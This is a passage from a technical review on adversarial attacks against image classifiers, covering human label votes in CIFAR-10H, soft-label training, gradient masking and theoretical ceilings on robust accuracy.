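An attack counted as imperceptible if its two mean ratings differed by no more than 0.2. All six attacks exceeded that limit by a wide margin. The attack that fooled the network most often was also the most obvious to people, and the least obvious one rarely fooled the network. The robust target network may partly explain these results, since fooling it may require larger changes than fooling an ordinary network.

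Participants never named the object, so these ratings do not show how many of the supposed successes people would reject because the label had become wrong. A lizard with unnatural colors can look edited and still be a lizard, and a flawless picture of a different animal would pass as real. SCOOTER tests whether the change is hard to notice, which is one condition in the definition by Fazlija and colleagues, but not whether the most popular human label stayed the same. The label is most in doubt for ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form.

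The closest available figure for rejected labels comes from the restricted attack on CIFAR-10, where the judges rejected the labels of 727 of 2,629 images (28 percent). This figure cannot be used as an estimate for unrestricted attacks, because they change images in other ways and usually start from larger ones.

SCOOTER's treatment of disagreement would also make it hard to determine a verdict on each image. The researchers compared average ratings, using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between images. If half the raters are sure an image is real and the other half are sure it is modified, its average is zero, the same as if everyone were unsure. Many images also had too few raters to reveal a split. The 61 participants who judged Natural Color Fool gave 3,050 ratings to about 2,735 attacked images, or roughly one rating per image. AdvPP, which produced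 far fewer successful attacks, averaged about ten ratings per image.

The same judgments can lead to different numbers of rejections, depending on the rule for handling disagreement. The attacked tabby meets the label condition of Fazlija and colleagues and would usually pass the rule from the CIFAR-10 study, but it would fail in the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, because the judges there must be unanimous.

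Some newer attacks deliberately add features of the wrong class. *NatADiff* (2025) steers an image generator toward pictures that contain features of both the intended class and the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. If the features of the attacker's class are strong enough, the network's supposed error may correctly describe part of the picture. A success rate based only on the network's output cannot distinguish this from a real mistake.

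Automated judges cannot yet reliably replace people in these tests. GPT-4o rated about 90 percent of the images from four of SCOOTER's attacks as modified, but only 61 percent of those from ACA and 29 percent of those from AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot. Natural Color Fool had the best combined score on standard measures of image quality, although people found its changes the most obvious. When asked to name the object, GPT-4 chose the gold label for 44 percent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 64 percent for the average person.

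## Experiments that train classifiers on human label distributions

Training on gold labels rewards a classifier for complete certainty, even about the animal in the fog, which 22 of 50 people called a horse. Peterson and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the distribution of people's votes in CIFAR-10H. They reported that these classifiers performed better on unfamiliar images and resisted adversarial attacks. Later experiments support part of the claim about unfamiliar images, but the evidence for adversarial resistance comes almost entirely from tests with one weak attack.

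### Vote shares as training targets

Training adjusts a network to reduce its cross-entropy, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the target:

cross-entropy = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the target share of class i, and qᵢ is the probability the network gives that class. With a gold label as the target, the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded class and keeps falling as that probability approaches 100 percent. If the target is instead a vote of 28 for "deer" and 22 for "horse", the loss is lowest when the network gives "deer" 56 percent and "horse" 44 percent.

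Peterson and colleagues trained eight network architectures on the vote shares and, separately, on the gold labels of the same images. CIFAR-10H covers only the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so each run used 9,000 of these for training, and the larger CIFAR-10 training set served as a test set. The other test sets were progressively less like the training images. The least similar, ImageNet-Far, consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs of related but different things, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

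Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on ImageNet-Far. Accuracy rose for every architecture on every test set. Cross-entropy against the gold labels improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far. The networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

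Some of the gain in accuracy could come from new human judgments correcting wrong original labels, rather than from the use of soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects using handwritten digits. About six people judged each image, and the researchers trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the full distributions. Training on the distributions gave somewhat higher accuracy than training on the majority labels, but its main benefit was to bring the networks' probabilities closer to the human ones on difficult images.

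Correcting wrong labels should matter little on CIFAR-10, since Northcutt and colleagues found few of them in its test set. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, ruled out any effect of corrections by deriving both vote shares and majority labels from the CIFAR-10H votes. Their network reached 86.9 percent accuracy with vote shares and 85.7 percent with majority labels, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. Cross-entropy against the human votes was 0.51 with vote shares and 0.73 with majority labels. Other tests found no gain in accuracy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports statistically indistinguishable accuracies on a hard subset of CIFAR-10H, and in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) a small network reached 47 percent with either kind of label. Training on votes therefore reliably improves a network's probabilities,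 but its effect on accuracy is small and uncertain.

### Human votes compared with artificially softened labels

Any soft label discourages extreme confidence, whether or not it reflects what people see. To isolate the effect of the human votes, Peterson and colleagues compared vote shares with two simpler kinds of soft label. Mixup blends two training images and their gold labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70 percent cat and 30 percent truck gets that label. Class averages give every picture of a cat the same soft label, the average of the votes on all the cats, so they contain human information but none about the individual picture.

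The researchers trained the eight architectures on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with gold labels, then continued training on the test images with each kind of label. In one version, they drew a single label at random from an image's votes each time the image was used in training. The table averages the cross-entropies they report for the eight architectures (lower is better). CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 newer images similar to those in CIFAR-10.

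| Labels in the second stage | Against held-out human votes | Against held-out gold labels | Against gold labels of CIFAR-10.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Class averages | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Vote shares | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Labels drawn from the votes | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The networks trained on votes predicted new human votes best by a clear margin, so they had learned something about how people see individual pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, however, training on vote shares beat both mixup and class averages for only five of the eight architectures, and its average advantage over class averages was 0.01. Training on labels drawn at random from the votes matched or beat both alternatives there for every architecture.

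Peterson and colleagues found that training on human labels did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, but they report no gain. In the comparison by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, mixup had the highest accuracy, at 88.2 percent, although classifiers trained on vote shares again fit the human votes better.

### The attack results

Peterson and colleagues then ran adversarial attacks on the networks from this second experiment that were trained on human vote shares or gold labels. They did not attack the networks trained with mixup or class averages, so even a clear gain in robustness could have come from softer labels in general rather than from human votes.

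The first attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. For each pixel, it determines whether a higher or lower value would increase the loss, then moves the pixel by the full budget in that direction. With a budget of 4/255, average accuracy under attack was about 21 percent for models trained on gold labels and 24.5 percent for those trained on vote shares. Accuracy was higher with vote shares for five architectures, by up to 12 points, lower for two and the same for one. Cross-entropy was lower for all eight, and its average halved from 5.65 to 2.83. Budgets of up to 8/255 gave similar results.

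The second attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps of the same kind and keeps the total change within the budget. With a budget of 4/255, it reduced accuracy to 0 percent for the networks trained on gold labels and to 1 percent for those trained on vote shares. The paper's text does not state the number of steps. The loss rose more slowly for the networks trained on vote shares and soon leveled off. Peterson and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs much more effort to fool these networks.

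Loss is a poor measure of that effort. A cross-entropy of 5.65 corresponds to a probability of about 0.4 percent for the gold label, and 2.83 corresponds to about 6 percent. At either level, the network usually predicts another class. The networks trained on votes were less confident in their wrong answers, but an attacker who needs only a wrong answer still succeeds on 99 percent of the images.

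Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, has a far larger effect. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) reports results for a standard version on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, twice the one above. Accuracy was 56.6 percent under FGSM, 50.6 percent under 20 steps of PGD and 47.0 percent under AutoAttack.

Collins and colleagues repeated part of the FGSM test with three architectures, using soft labels for 900 of the 7,000 training images. The loss after an attack averaged 15.5 with gold labels and 8.8 with CIFAR-10H vote shares, but the 95 percent intervals (±7.5 and ±1.8) overlap. Uniform labels, which contain no information about the picture, gave a loss of 10.2 ± 3.8, so the test could not show whether any benefit came from the human votes or from soft labels in general. The researchers also tried PGD but found the measure unstable.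 Nobody seems to have run AutoAttack on networks trained on the CIFAR-10H votes.

A stronger test matters because artificially softened labels have already produced misleading results. Label smoothing softens labels by moving a little probability from the gold label to the other classes. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) found that this improved robustness against FGSM and three other attacks. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concluded that the robustness is not real or stable, because attackers can overcome it with larger steps, restarts or different starting points.

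The likely reason is gradient masking. Attacks such as FGSM and PGD follow the slope of the loss, and some training methods flatten that slope near the training images. The attack then has no clear slope to follow, even though images that would fool the network still exist within the allowed perturbation. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that label smoothing can cause this in adversarial training too. AutoAttack is less affected by gradient masking because one of its four attacks doesn't use slopes.

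### Fixed labels as noise in adversarial training

Adversarial training normally gives each attacked image the gold label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this makes the target wrong, because the perturbation can shift the image's true label distribution while the copied label stays the same. After the attack on the tabby, 27 of 50 people (54 percent) still say "cat", but the training target is 100 percent "cat", so 46 percent of the probability should be on other labels.

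Their proof starts from an ideal classifier that outputs the true label distribution, and it assumes that the labels of the clean images follow that distribution. An attack of size ε on this classifier moves at least the following amount of probability between classes:

(ε / 2) × (1 − f_y) × (σ_m / L) − (ε² / 4) × σ_M

Here f_y is the true probability of the recorded class before the attack, while L, σ_m and σ_M describe the slope and curvature of the classifier's output near the image. The first term grows with the size of the attack and the ambiguity of the original image. For an unambiguous image, f_y is 1 and the first term is zero, so the formula does not guarantee any shift. The theorem is therefore most informative about images that were ambiguous before the attack.

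Dong and colleagues use this argument to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images begins to fall when adversarial training continues too long. They suggest that wrong targets cause much of this decline. Ordinary training on a fixed set of attacked images also produced overfitting, but training on images with much stronger random noise did not. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when networks memorize deliberately wrong labels, their error under attack rises faster than their ordinary error.

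These results fit the explanation, but none of them includes human judgments of attacked training images. Dong and colleagues estimate the true label distribution with an adversarially trained network and offer a proof that the estimate is close. The proof gives a useful bound on the error only if many training images lie near one another. If almost every image has no others nearby, the bound exceeds the largest possible error.

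Bartoldson and colleagues collected human judgments that give more direct evidence that a label copied from the original image can be wrong after an attack. With perturbations of up to 8/255, about 7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images fooled their network and had an invalid label after the attack, though some of those labels were already doubtful before it.

### Soft labels made by a model

Without votes on attacked training images, researchers have let networks supply the soft labels. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, keep a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. They mix the copy's output for the clean image with the gold label:

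target = λ × (output of the copy) + (1 − λ) × (gold label)

A setting called temperature controls how evenly the copy spreads its probabilities. Early in training, a high temperature makes them nearly uniform. As the copy improves, the method lowers the temperature and raises λ to give the copy more influence. If the copy ranks another class first, the method reduces λ for that image so that the gold label keeps the highest probability.

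On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.8 to 50.4 percent at the best point in training, and from 43.2 to 47.2 percent at the end. Dong and colleagues' method, which takes its labels from another network's output for the attacked image, gained 1.7 percentage points at its best and 7.4 at the end. Soft labels thus mainly prevent the late decline. Stopping training earlier also avoids much of that decline, so soft labels add less than two points beyond it.

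In *LTD*, Chen and Lee (2021) justify their method, Low Temperature Distillation, by citing ambiguous digits and ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. They take soft labels from a network trained on unmodified images. At the best temperature, 5, their network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 55.1 percent, compared with 53.1 percent for a published network trained on gold labels.

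Accuracy was already 54.4 percent at temperature 1. According to the paper, networks trained on CIFAR-10 give very one-sided probabilities without a higher temperature, so the labels at temperature 1 must have been close to the gold labels. Much of the gain may therefore come from something other than a better description of ambiguity. At temperatures of 15 and 20, the networks appeared almost perfectly robust during training but scored 0 percent under AutoAttack, a severe case of gradient masking.

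*Soften to Defend* (2024) also uses soft labels generated by a model, and tests them after replacing the labels of 40 percent of the training images with random ones. Success in that test shows that the method works despite random errors, which have little in common with people disagreeing over whether an image shows a cat or a dog.

### Why better targets do not settle whether an attack is valid

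Labels generated by models can improve training without matching the labels people give. Peterson and colleagues averaged the predictions of eight networks trained on gold labels, and the average had a cross-entropy of 0.41 against human votes. Individual networks further trained on vote shares matched the votes more closely, with cross-entropies between 0.26 and 0.35.

Pavlovic and colleagues found a larger mismatch in Ambiguous-MNIST, a collection of generated digits that blend two numerals and are labeled by a model. The human majority chose a different digit from the model's label for about a third of these images, compared with about 3 percent of ordinary handwritten digits. The generated digits are ambiguous by design, so this rate does not apply to photographs. But the model's labels were least reliable on ambiguous images, where soft labels matter most.

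These studies still use gold labels to compute AutoAttack scores, whichever labels the network learned from. The method of Wu and colleagues trains the network to rank "horse" first for an attacked image of a horse, even when most people now see a dog. It is therefore unclear from the method's 1.6-point gain how many of the remaining failures have valid gold labels.

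## Theoretical limits on robustness when labels are uncertain

If 60 percent of people call an image a cat and 40 percent call it a dog, no fixed answer can agree with a randomly chosen person more than 60 percent of the time. Even the best answer, "cat", has an error rate of 40 percent on that image. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all images:

Bayes error = average over x of [ 1 − maxₖ p(k | x) ]

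Here p(k | x) is the probability that image x has label k. An attack can add to the errors that no classifier could avoid, and several theorists have tried to calculate how many of the errors under attack are unavoidable in this sense.

### Bayes error without an attack

The Bayes error for the CIFAR-10H votes is at most 5 percent. The average participant chose the gold label 95 percent of the time, so a classifier that always output the gold label would agree with a randomly chosen participant just as often, and the best possible classifier would do at least as well.

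This limit applies only if the classifier has to match a randomly drawn vote. Benchmarks compare its output with the gold label, which it can match every time even if people disagree. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022), Ishida, Yamane and colleagues merged the ten classes into two, for example by setting land animals and road vehicles against everything else, and estimated the Bayes error as the average share of votes for the less popular side. In all four groupings they tried, a Vision Transformer network made fewer errors on the gold labels than this estimated minimum.

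The discrepancy most likely arises because the gold labels originated in search terms for full-size photographs, whereas the CIFAR-10H participants saw only the shrunken versions and were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues instead drew the test labels at random from the votes, the network's error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it, as the theory requires. Memorization of test images doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the network's error was also below the estimate on the newer photographs of CIFAR-10.1.

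The limited number of votes per image doesn't explain why a classifier would exceed the accuracy limit estimated from those votes. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that having few votes makes the estimated Bayes error too low on average, which makes the accuracy limit too high. With 50 votes per image, this bias is at most 0.28 percentage points for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. A Bayes error calculated from human votes therefore doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy measured with gold labels, and limits on robust accuracy calculated from such votes need the same caution.

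### The extra error near a class boundary

Attacks can create unavoidable errors even where nobody disagrees about a label. Suppose that each input is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and that the true label is "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" above it. The Bayes error is zero. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.05, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.5 fails on every input between 0.45 and 0.55, or 10 percent of inputs. Moving the switch to 0.55 protects all the cats, but every dog between 0.5 and 0.6 now fails, so the total is still 10 percent.

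These failures exist only under the carried-label definition, because when the attacker moves an input from 0.48 to 0.52, its correct label becomes dog. A limit based on carried labels therefore counts some correct answers as errors.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, describe the cost near a boundary for any classifier with two classes. Their theorem is

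½ (E₀ + B) ≤ E_attack ≤ E₀ + B

where E_attack is the error under attack in excess of the Bayes error, E₀ is the excess without an attack, and B is the share of inputs for which an attacker can change the output. In the example above, E₀ is zero, while B and E_attack are both 10 percent.

Knowing the true distribution exactly does not always remove this error. If a small pocket of dogs lies among the cats, a classifier can label the whole region "cat" and get those dogs wrong, or it can label the pocket "dog" and create another boundary for attackers to exploit. In the worst cases, as attacks get smaller, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to their size, or even more slowly.

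However, robustness need not greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that a sufficiently flexible robust classifier stays close to the best ordinary one. For a budget ε, their distance is at most of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the best ordinary classifier is.

None of these results gives a numerical limit on robustness for photographs. The theorem on unavoidable loss of accuracy also assumes that inputs of every kind occur, including those halfway between two classes. If every photograph of a cat differed from every photograph of a dog by more than twice the largest allowed perturbation, a classifier could place its boundary in the gap and be robust without losing accuracy.

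### A numerical bound for CIFAR-10

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49 percent with a perturbation budget of 2/255. An image counts toward certified robust accuracy only if a proof guarantees the right output for every modification within the budget. The best certified result rose from 53.89 percent in 2017 to 62.84 percent in 2023, so the bound would leave little room for progress.

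For this calculation, Zhang and Sun estimate how densely each class fills the space of possible pixel values, rather than using human votes. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every known image and adds up the bumps. They then blur each class over a region the size of the budget, because a robust classifier must give every point in that region the image's label. The blurred classes overlap at least as much as the original ones, so the Bayes error can't decrease. Finally, they count a point as lost if both its own class and another blurred class lie within the budget, and add the Bayes error from all other points.

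On Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescents in a plane, blurring raises the Bayes error from 8.54 to 9.24 percent. The full calculation gives a bound of 85.72 percent, and a network trained for certified robustness reached 84.24 percent.

The method is much less convincing for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the dataset's 60,000 images are far too few to map a space with that many dimensions. The estimated overlap between classes therefore depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

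The formula also applies the budget twice, first to blur the classes and then to count the points near a boundary. For example, two classes might lie on a line, separated by an empty gap 2.5 times as wide as the budget. A classifier that switches in the middle of the gap resists every attack within the budget, because the nearest input of either class is 1.25 budgets away. But blurring extends each class by one budget into the gap, which leaves only half a budget between them. The formula then counts the extended edges as too close to each other and gives a nonzero unavoidable error, although the true value is zero.

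Results from actual networks also cast doubt on the figure of 67.49 percent. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) certified, with high probability, accuracies of 81 percent for changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.25 and 63 percent for up to 0.5. A change of 2/255 in every pixel value has an L2 norm of about 0.435, so its certified accuracy against such changes must lie between those two figures and may have exceeded 67.49 percent.

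The record CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the bound. It kept 73.71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, four times the budget in the bound. AutoAttack can miss successful perturbations, so this figure doesn't strictly refute the bound. But if the bound held for every classifier, AutoAttack must have missed successful perturbations a quarter of the permitted size on more than 6 percent of the test images, which is hard to believe of a standard attack program.

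Zhang and Sun also prove a stricter theorem, under which an image with any label uncertainty can't count toward robust accuracy. Applied to the CIFAR-10H votes, it would cap robust accuracy at about 36 percent, because people are unanimous on only about that share of images. The cap would apply even if the attack changed nothing, and a single accidental click among 51 votes would exclude an image. Zhang and Sun suggest that such severe limits may be a reason to rethink how researchers define robustness.

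One can relax the robustness requirement by letting a small share of the modifications within the budget succeed. Zhang and Sun (2024) prove in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* that the upper limit on robust accuracy rises as this share grows. The relaxed requirement suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, better than attacks, because an attacker searches for the modifications that succeed.

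### From human votes to error regions

Zhang and Evans bring the human votes into the calculation. Their label uncertainty score for an image is

score = 1 − (share for the gold label) + (largest share for any other class)

Of the fifty people who labeled the animal in the fog, 28 chose the gold label "deer" and 22 chose "horse", so the image's score is 1 − 0.56 + 0.44 = 0.88. The score also depends on whether the dissenters agree with each other. If five of fifty people reject the gold label, the image scores 0.20 if they all name the same class but 0.12 if each names a different one.

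More than 80 percent of CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.1, which for 51 votes means at most four people rejected the gold label. About 2 percent score above 0.7, the value for a 65 to 35 split between two classes.

To connect the scores with attacks, Zhang and Evans consider a classifier's error region, the set of all inputs that it gets wrong. An attack succeeds if it can move an input into this region. Expanding the region by the budget in every direction therefore gives the set of all inputs that an attacker can exploit:

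robust accuracy = 1 − (share of inputs in the expanded error region)

A perfect classifier has no error region under this own-label definition, so there is nothing to expand and no limit on its robustness. The theory therefore covers only classifiers that misclassify at least a share α of clean inputs. Their robust accuracy is highest when expanding the error region adds as little to it as possible.

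In some spaces, a classifier that errs on even a few percent of inputs must have an error close to almost every input. Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, where a typical input is about 55 units from the center. If a classifier errs on 5 percent of the inputs, an attacker who can move an input by just 4 units can reach an error from at least 99 percent of them, however the errors are arranged. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. If photographs had the same property, no classifier with ordinary error rates could be robust.

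This does not seem to hold for photographs. Earlier researchers measured the effect on CIFAR-10 and found that it still allowed robust accuracy of around 90 percent, far above what any network had achieved.

Zhang and Evans object that these estimates use only the positions of the images, so shuffling every label would not change the result. They give the example of two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The error region that expands least lies at the outer edge of one cloud, far from the other class. Any sensible classifier would be right there, and real classifiers tend to make their errors between the clouds instead.

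They therefore add a condition on the human votes, which turns the calculation into a constrained problem:

- minimize the share of inputs in the expanded error region
- while the region itself holds at least a share α of the inputs
- and the images in it have an average label uncertainty score of at least γ

To choose γ, they looked at the images that leading robust models got wrong without an attack. The average scores of these errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set, so they set γ to 0.17. The average score of a classifier's errors also rises as the classifier becomes more accurate. This suggests that improving networks get the clear images right first, so doubtful images make up a growing share of their errors.

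An average of 0.17 is still modest. An image has that score when 91.5 percent of people choose the gold label and 8.5 percent choose one other class. The average could also come from many clear images and a few that are very ambiguous or mislabeled.

### The estimated ceiling

No one can check every possible error region, so Zhang and Evans search for a good one. They use half of the 10,000 test images to build a region from a few boxes in pixel space. For each box, the program tries different images as the center and a range of sizes, and discards any candidate whose average score is below γ. It keeps the box that takes in the fewest additional images when enlarged by the budget, then places the next. They use the other half of the images to measure the region and its expansion.

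The table compares the resulting ceilings on robust accuracy with and without the condition on label uncertainty.

| Clean error of at least | Budget | Ceiling ignoring labels | Ceiling with uncertain labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| 5% | 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| 8% | 8/255 | about 90% | about 82% |

The best network at the time had a clean error of 8 percent and a robust accuracy of 66 percent, so it failed on 34 percent of the images under attack. Clean errors account for 8 of these 34 points, the expansion of an error region chosen without regard to labels accounts for another 2, and the condition on label uncertainty adds 8 more. The estimated ceiling does not explain the remaining 16 points, which are almost half of the failures.

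Uncertain labels lower the upper limit on robustness more than concentration of measure does, at least for classifiers with 8 percent clean error. At 5 percent clean error and the same budget, uncertain labels lower the limit by only 1.4 points. Repeated runs of the search varied by about one point, so even that difference is uncertain.

A network by Bartoldson and colleagues has since narrowed the gap between robust accuracy and its estimated ceiling, reaching 73.7 percent robust accuracy with 6.3 percent clean error. Because the ceiling falls as clean error rises, this network's ceiling should lie between 82 and 91 percent, at least 8 points above its robust accuracy.

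Sampling error aside, 82 percent is a cautious estimate of what a classifier with such errors could achieve, not a proven maximum. A better search might find a region that expands less, which would raise the ceiling. Zhang and Evans prove that their estimate approaches the right value as the number of images and the complexity of the regions increase, but 5,000 images and five or ten boxes don't guarantee that it is close.

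The value of γ also comes from existing models, so the ceiling applies to classifiers that make the same kind of errors. A future network that made fewer errors, or made them on different images, would have a different ceiling. This dependence on model errors also distinguishes the ceiling from the human accuracy of about 90 percent that Bartoldson and colleagues calculated, which measures how well people recognize images attacked to fool one network.

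The ceiling also judges each perturbed image by its own correct label, whereas AutoAttack scores use the label carried over from the original image. The two are therefore comparable only to the extent that attacks within the budget preserve the correct label.

### Leaving out the most disputed images

In a simpler test that requires no search, Zhang and Evans let a robust network from 2019 abstain on the 2 percent of test images with label uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 rose from 59.5 to 60.4 percent, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 89.7 to 90.3 percent.

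They call the result promising, because the gain is close to the largest possible. If the network had failed on every one of the disputed images, robust accuracy would have risen to 0.595 / 0.98, or 60.7 percent. The percentages can be turned back into approximate numbers of images:

failures before: 10,000 × 0.405 = 4,050

failures after: 9,800 × 0.396 ≈ 3,880

Under attack, the network misclassified about 170 of the 200 disputed images, or 85 percent, compared with about 40 percent of the others. Human disagreement is therefore a good predictor of failure, but those 170 images make up only about 4 percent of the 4,050 failures. The same calculation for clean accuracy shows that the network misclassified about 80 of the 170 even without an attack. That leaves only about 90 failures, or 2 percent of the total, in which an attack changed a correct answer on an image with a strongly disputed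 label.

The result does not depend much on the threshold of 0.7. Fewer than 2,000 test images score 0.1 or more. Even if the network failed on every one of them, at least 2,050 of its failures, or just over half, would be on images that people label almost unanimously. The true share is probably higher, because that assumption is extreme.

Doubtful labels could account for a larger share of failures in stronger networks, because these networks fail on fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues' network failed on 2,629 images, so the 200 most disputed images could account for at most 8 percent of its failures. Disagreement this severe over clean CIFAR-10 images therefore explains few of the failures under attack, even for one of the most robust networks.

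Some images are hard for both people and networks, so the link between disagreement and failure does not show that doubtful labels cause the failures. Some of the most disputed images also have wrong labels. If people mostly agreed on another class for all 54 label errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed, those images would make up about a quarter of the 200 that the network skipped.

A working system could not copy the experiment directly, because new images do not come with fifty human votes each. Zhang and Evans tested whether confident learning, the method that Northcutt and colleagues used to find label errors, could replace the votes, and found it a poor substitute. For more than 30 percent of the images it flagged, every human vote had matched the gold label, and more than three quarters of the flagged images scored below 0.5. The same mismatch makes it difficult to extend the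 ceiling to datasets without repeated human labels.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that all the votes concern clean images. Abstaining on the basis of these votes therefore misses images that become doubtful only after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 attacked images invalid, and the 200 most disputed clean images could account for at most 200 of them. Before the attack, people had disagreed less, or not at all, about the remaining 500 or more.

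## Ways to score robustness against many human judgments

A benchmark can bring human votes into a robustness score by letting the classifier abstain on disputed images, dropping those images, accepting several labels for each, or comparing the classifier's probabilities with the votes. The same attack can succeed under one of these rules and fail under another, as an invented example shows.

A blurred photograph shows a small animal on a lawn, and its gold label is "cat". Of 51 people, 30 say "cat", 18 say "dog" and 3 say "frog". After an attack on the image, 24 people in a second panel of 51 say "cat", 24 say "dog" and 3 say "frog". The attack changes the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog". Its probability for "cat" falls from 0.80 to 0.25, its probability for "dog" rises from 0.15 to 0.70, and its probability for "frog" stays at 0.05.

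In the formulas below, p(k) is the share of people who choose class k for the original image, and q(k) is the probability the classifier gives that class. For the attacked image x′, the same quantities are p′(k) and q′(k), and f(x′) is the class the classifier predicts.

### Keep the gold label

Under the usual carried-label rule, an attack succeeds when f(x′) differs from the gold label, so the attack on the lawn photograph succeeds. The attacker only has to make the network rank another class above "cat", even if as many people now choose that class as choose "cat". The rule suits small perturbations of clear images. It needs no new human judgments, and it tests every network against the same labels, so scores from different years remain comparable.

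A small panel can check whether the gold labels are still correct after an attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports such a check on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Six people labeled 25 attacked images at each difficulty level, and their average accuracy was above 93 percent at every level. This supports most of the labels, but if all six people rejected the label of one image, the average for that level would fall by only 4 points.

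The label condition of Fazlija and colleagues depends on the most popular human label. "Cat" and "dog" are now tied for the lawn photograph, so a single person can decide whether the attack succeeds. It succeeds if one "dog" voter switches to "cat", and fails if one "cat" voter switches to "dog", because the classifier's answer is then the most popular one.

A probability can replace this all-or-nothing verdict, as Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, propose. Their method uses the votes to simulate many possible divisions of opinion in the wider population. It then calculates

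uncertainty-adjusted accuracy = average over images of Pr [ f(x) is the most popular class, given the votes ]

If the method gives all 51 votes equal weight, the label "dog" scores about 0.04 on the lawn photograph with the old votes and 0.50 with the new ones.

This score accounts for uncertainty from having too few votes, but not for real ambiguity. If a million people split 51 to 49 percent between two classes, the leading class would be certain and the image would count as clear. For CIFAR-10H, Stutz and colleagues found only 178 of 10,000 images on which the leading class was less than 99 percent certain.

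They also compare sets of classes to capture ambiguity. The two most popular classes for the lawn photograph are "cat" and "dog", which are also the classifier's top two both before and after the attack, so it is correct in both cases.

Stutz and colleagues evaluated classifiers for 419 skin conditions against ranked diagnoses from several dermatologists. The leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. Accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between simulated divisions of opinion among the dermatologists, and the classifiers ranked differently when the score compared sets of diagnoses instead of single ones.

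### Count only images on which people agree

An agreement rule keeps an attacked image only if

largest p′(k) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold such as 80 percent. Robust accuracy is then the share of the remaining images on which the classifier gives the leading human answer. The lawn photograph drops out with either set of votes. To score a success, the attacker has to fool the classifier with an image that people still find clear.

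This rule suits unrestricted attacks, because nobody can assume the original label still applies. Brown and colleagues designed a strict version for their bird-or-bicycle contest. At least three people would judge each submitted image. They would say whether it contains a bird, and separately whether it contains a bicycle, marking each yes or no as "definitely" or "not sure". "Definitely" also means the judge is confident nobody else will give the opposite answer.

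An image counts only if every judge says "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other. The object must also fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden, and it must be real rather than a toy or a painting.

The "not sure" options matter because three people can agree by chance. If the judges of the attacked lawn photograph had to name a class, all three would say "cat" about 10 percent of the time. The proposed contest allows a team ten submissions a day, and ten equally ambiguous pictures would give the attacker about a two in three chance of at least one unanimous "cat". Defenders could also appeal to a review board, which could ask more people or decide for itself.

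The classifier may abstain on any attacked image, but it must correctly label at least 80 percent of the clean images in a private set. A single confident error defeats it, and the first classifier to last 90 days wins the main prize. Attackers may submit any image, so they still have many options under a strict agreement rule.

Rejecting images does more harm to a benchmark with a fixed set of test images, because each rejection shrinks the test set. Two networks may also be scored on different sets of images, as with the cleaned CIFAR-10 benchmark.

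### Accept any label in a reviewed set

With an accepted label set A(x′), an attack succeeds only if

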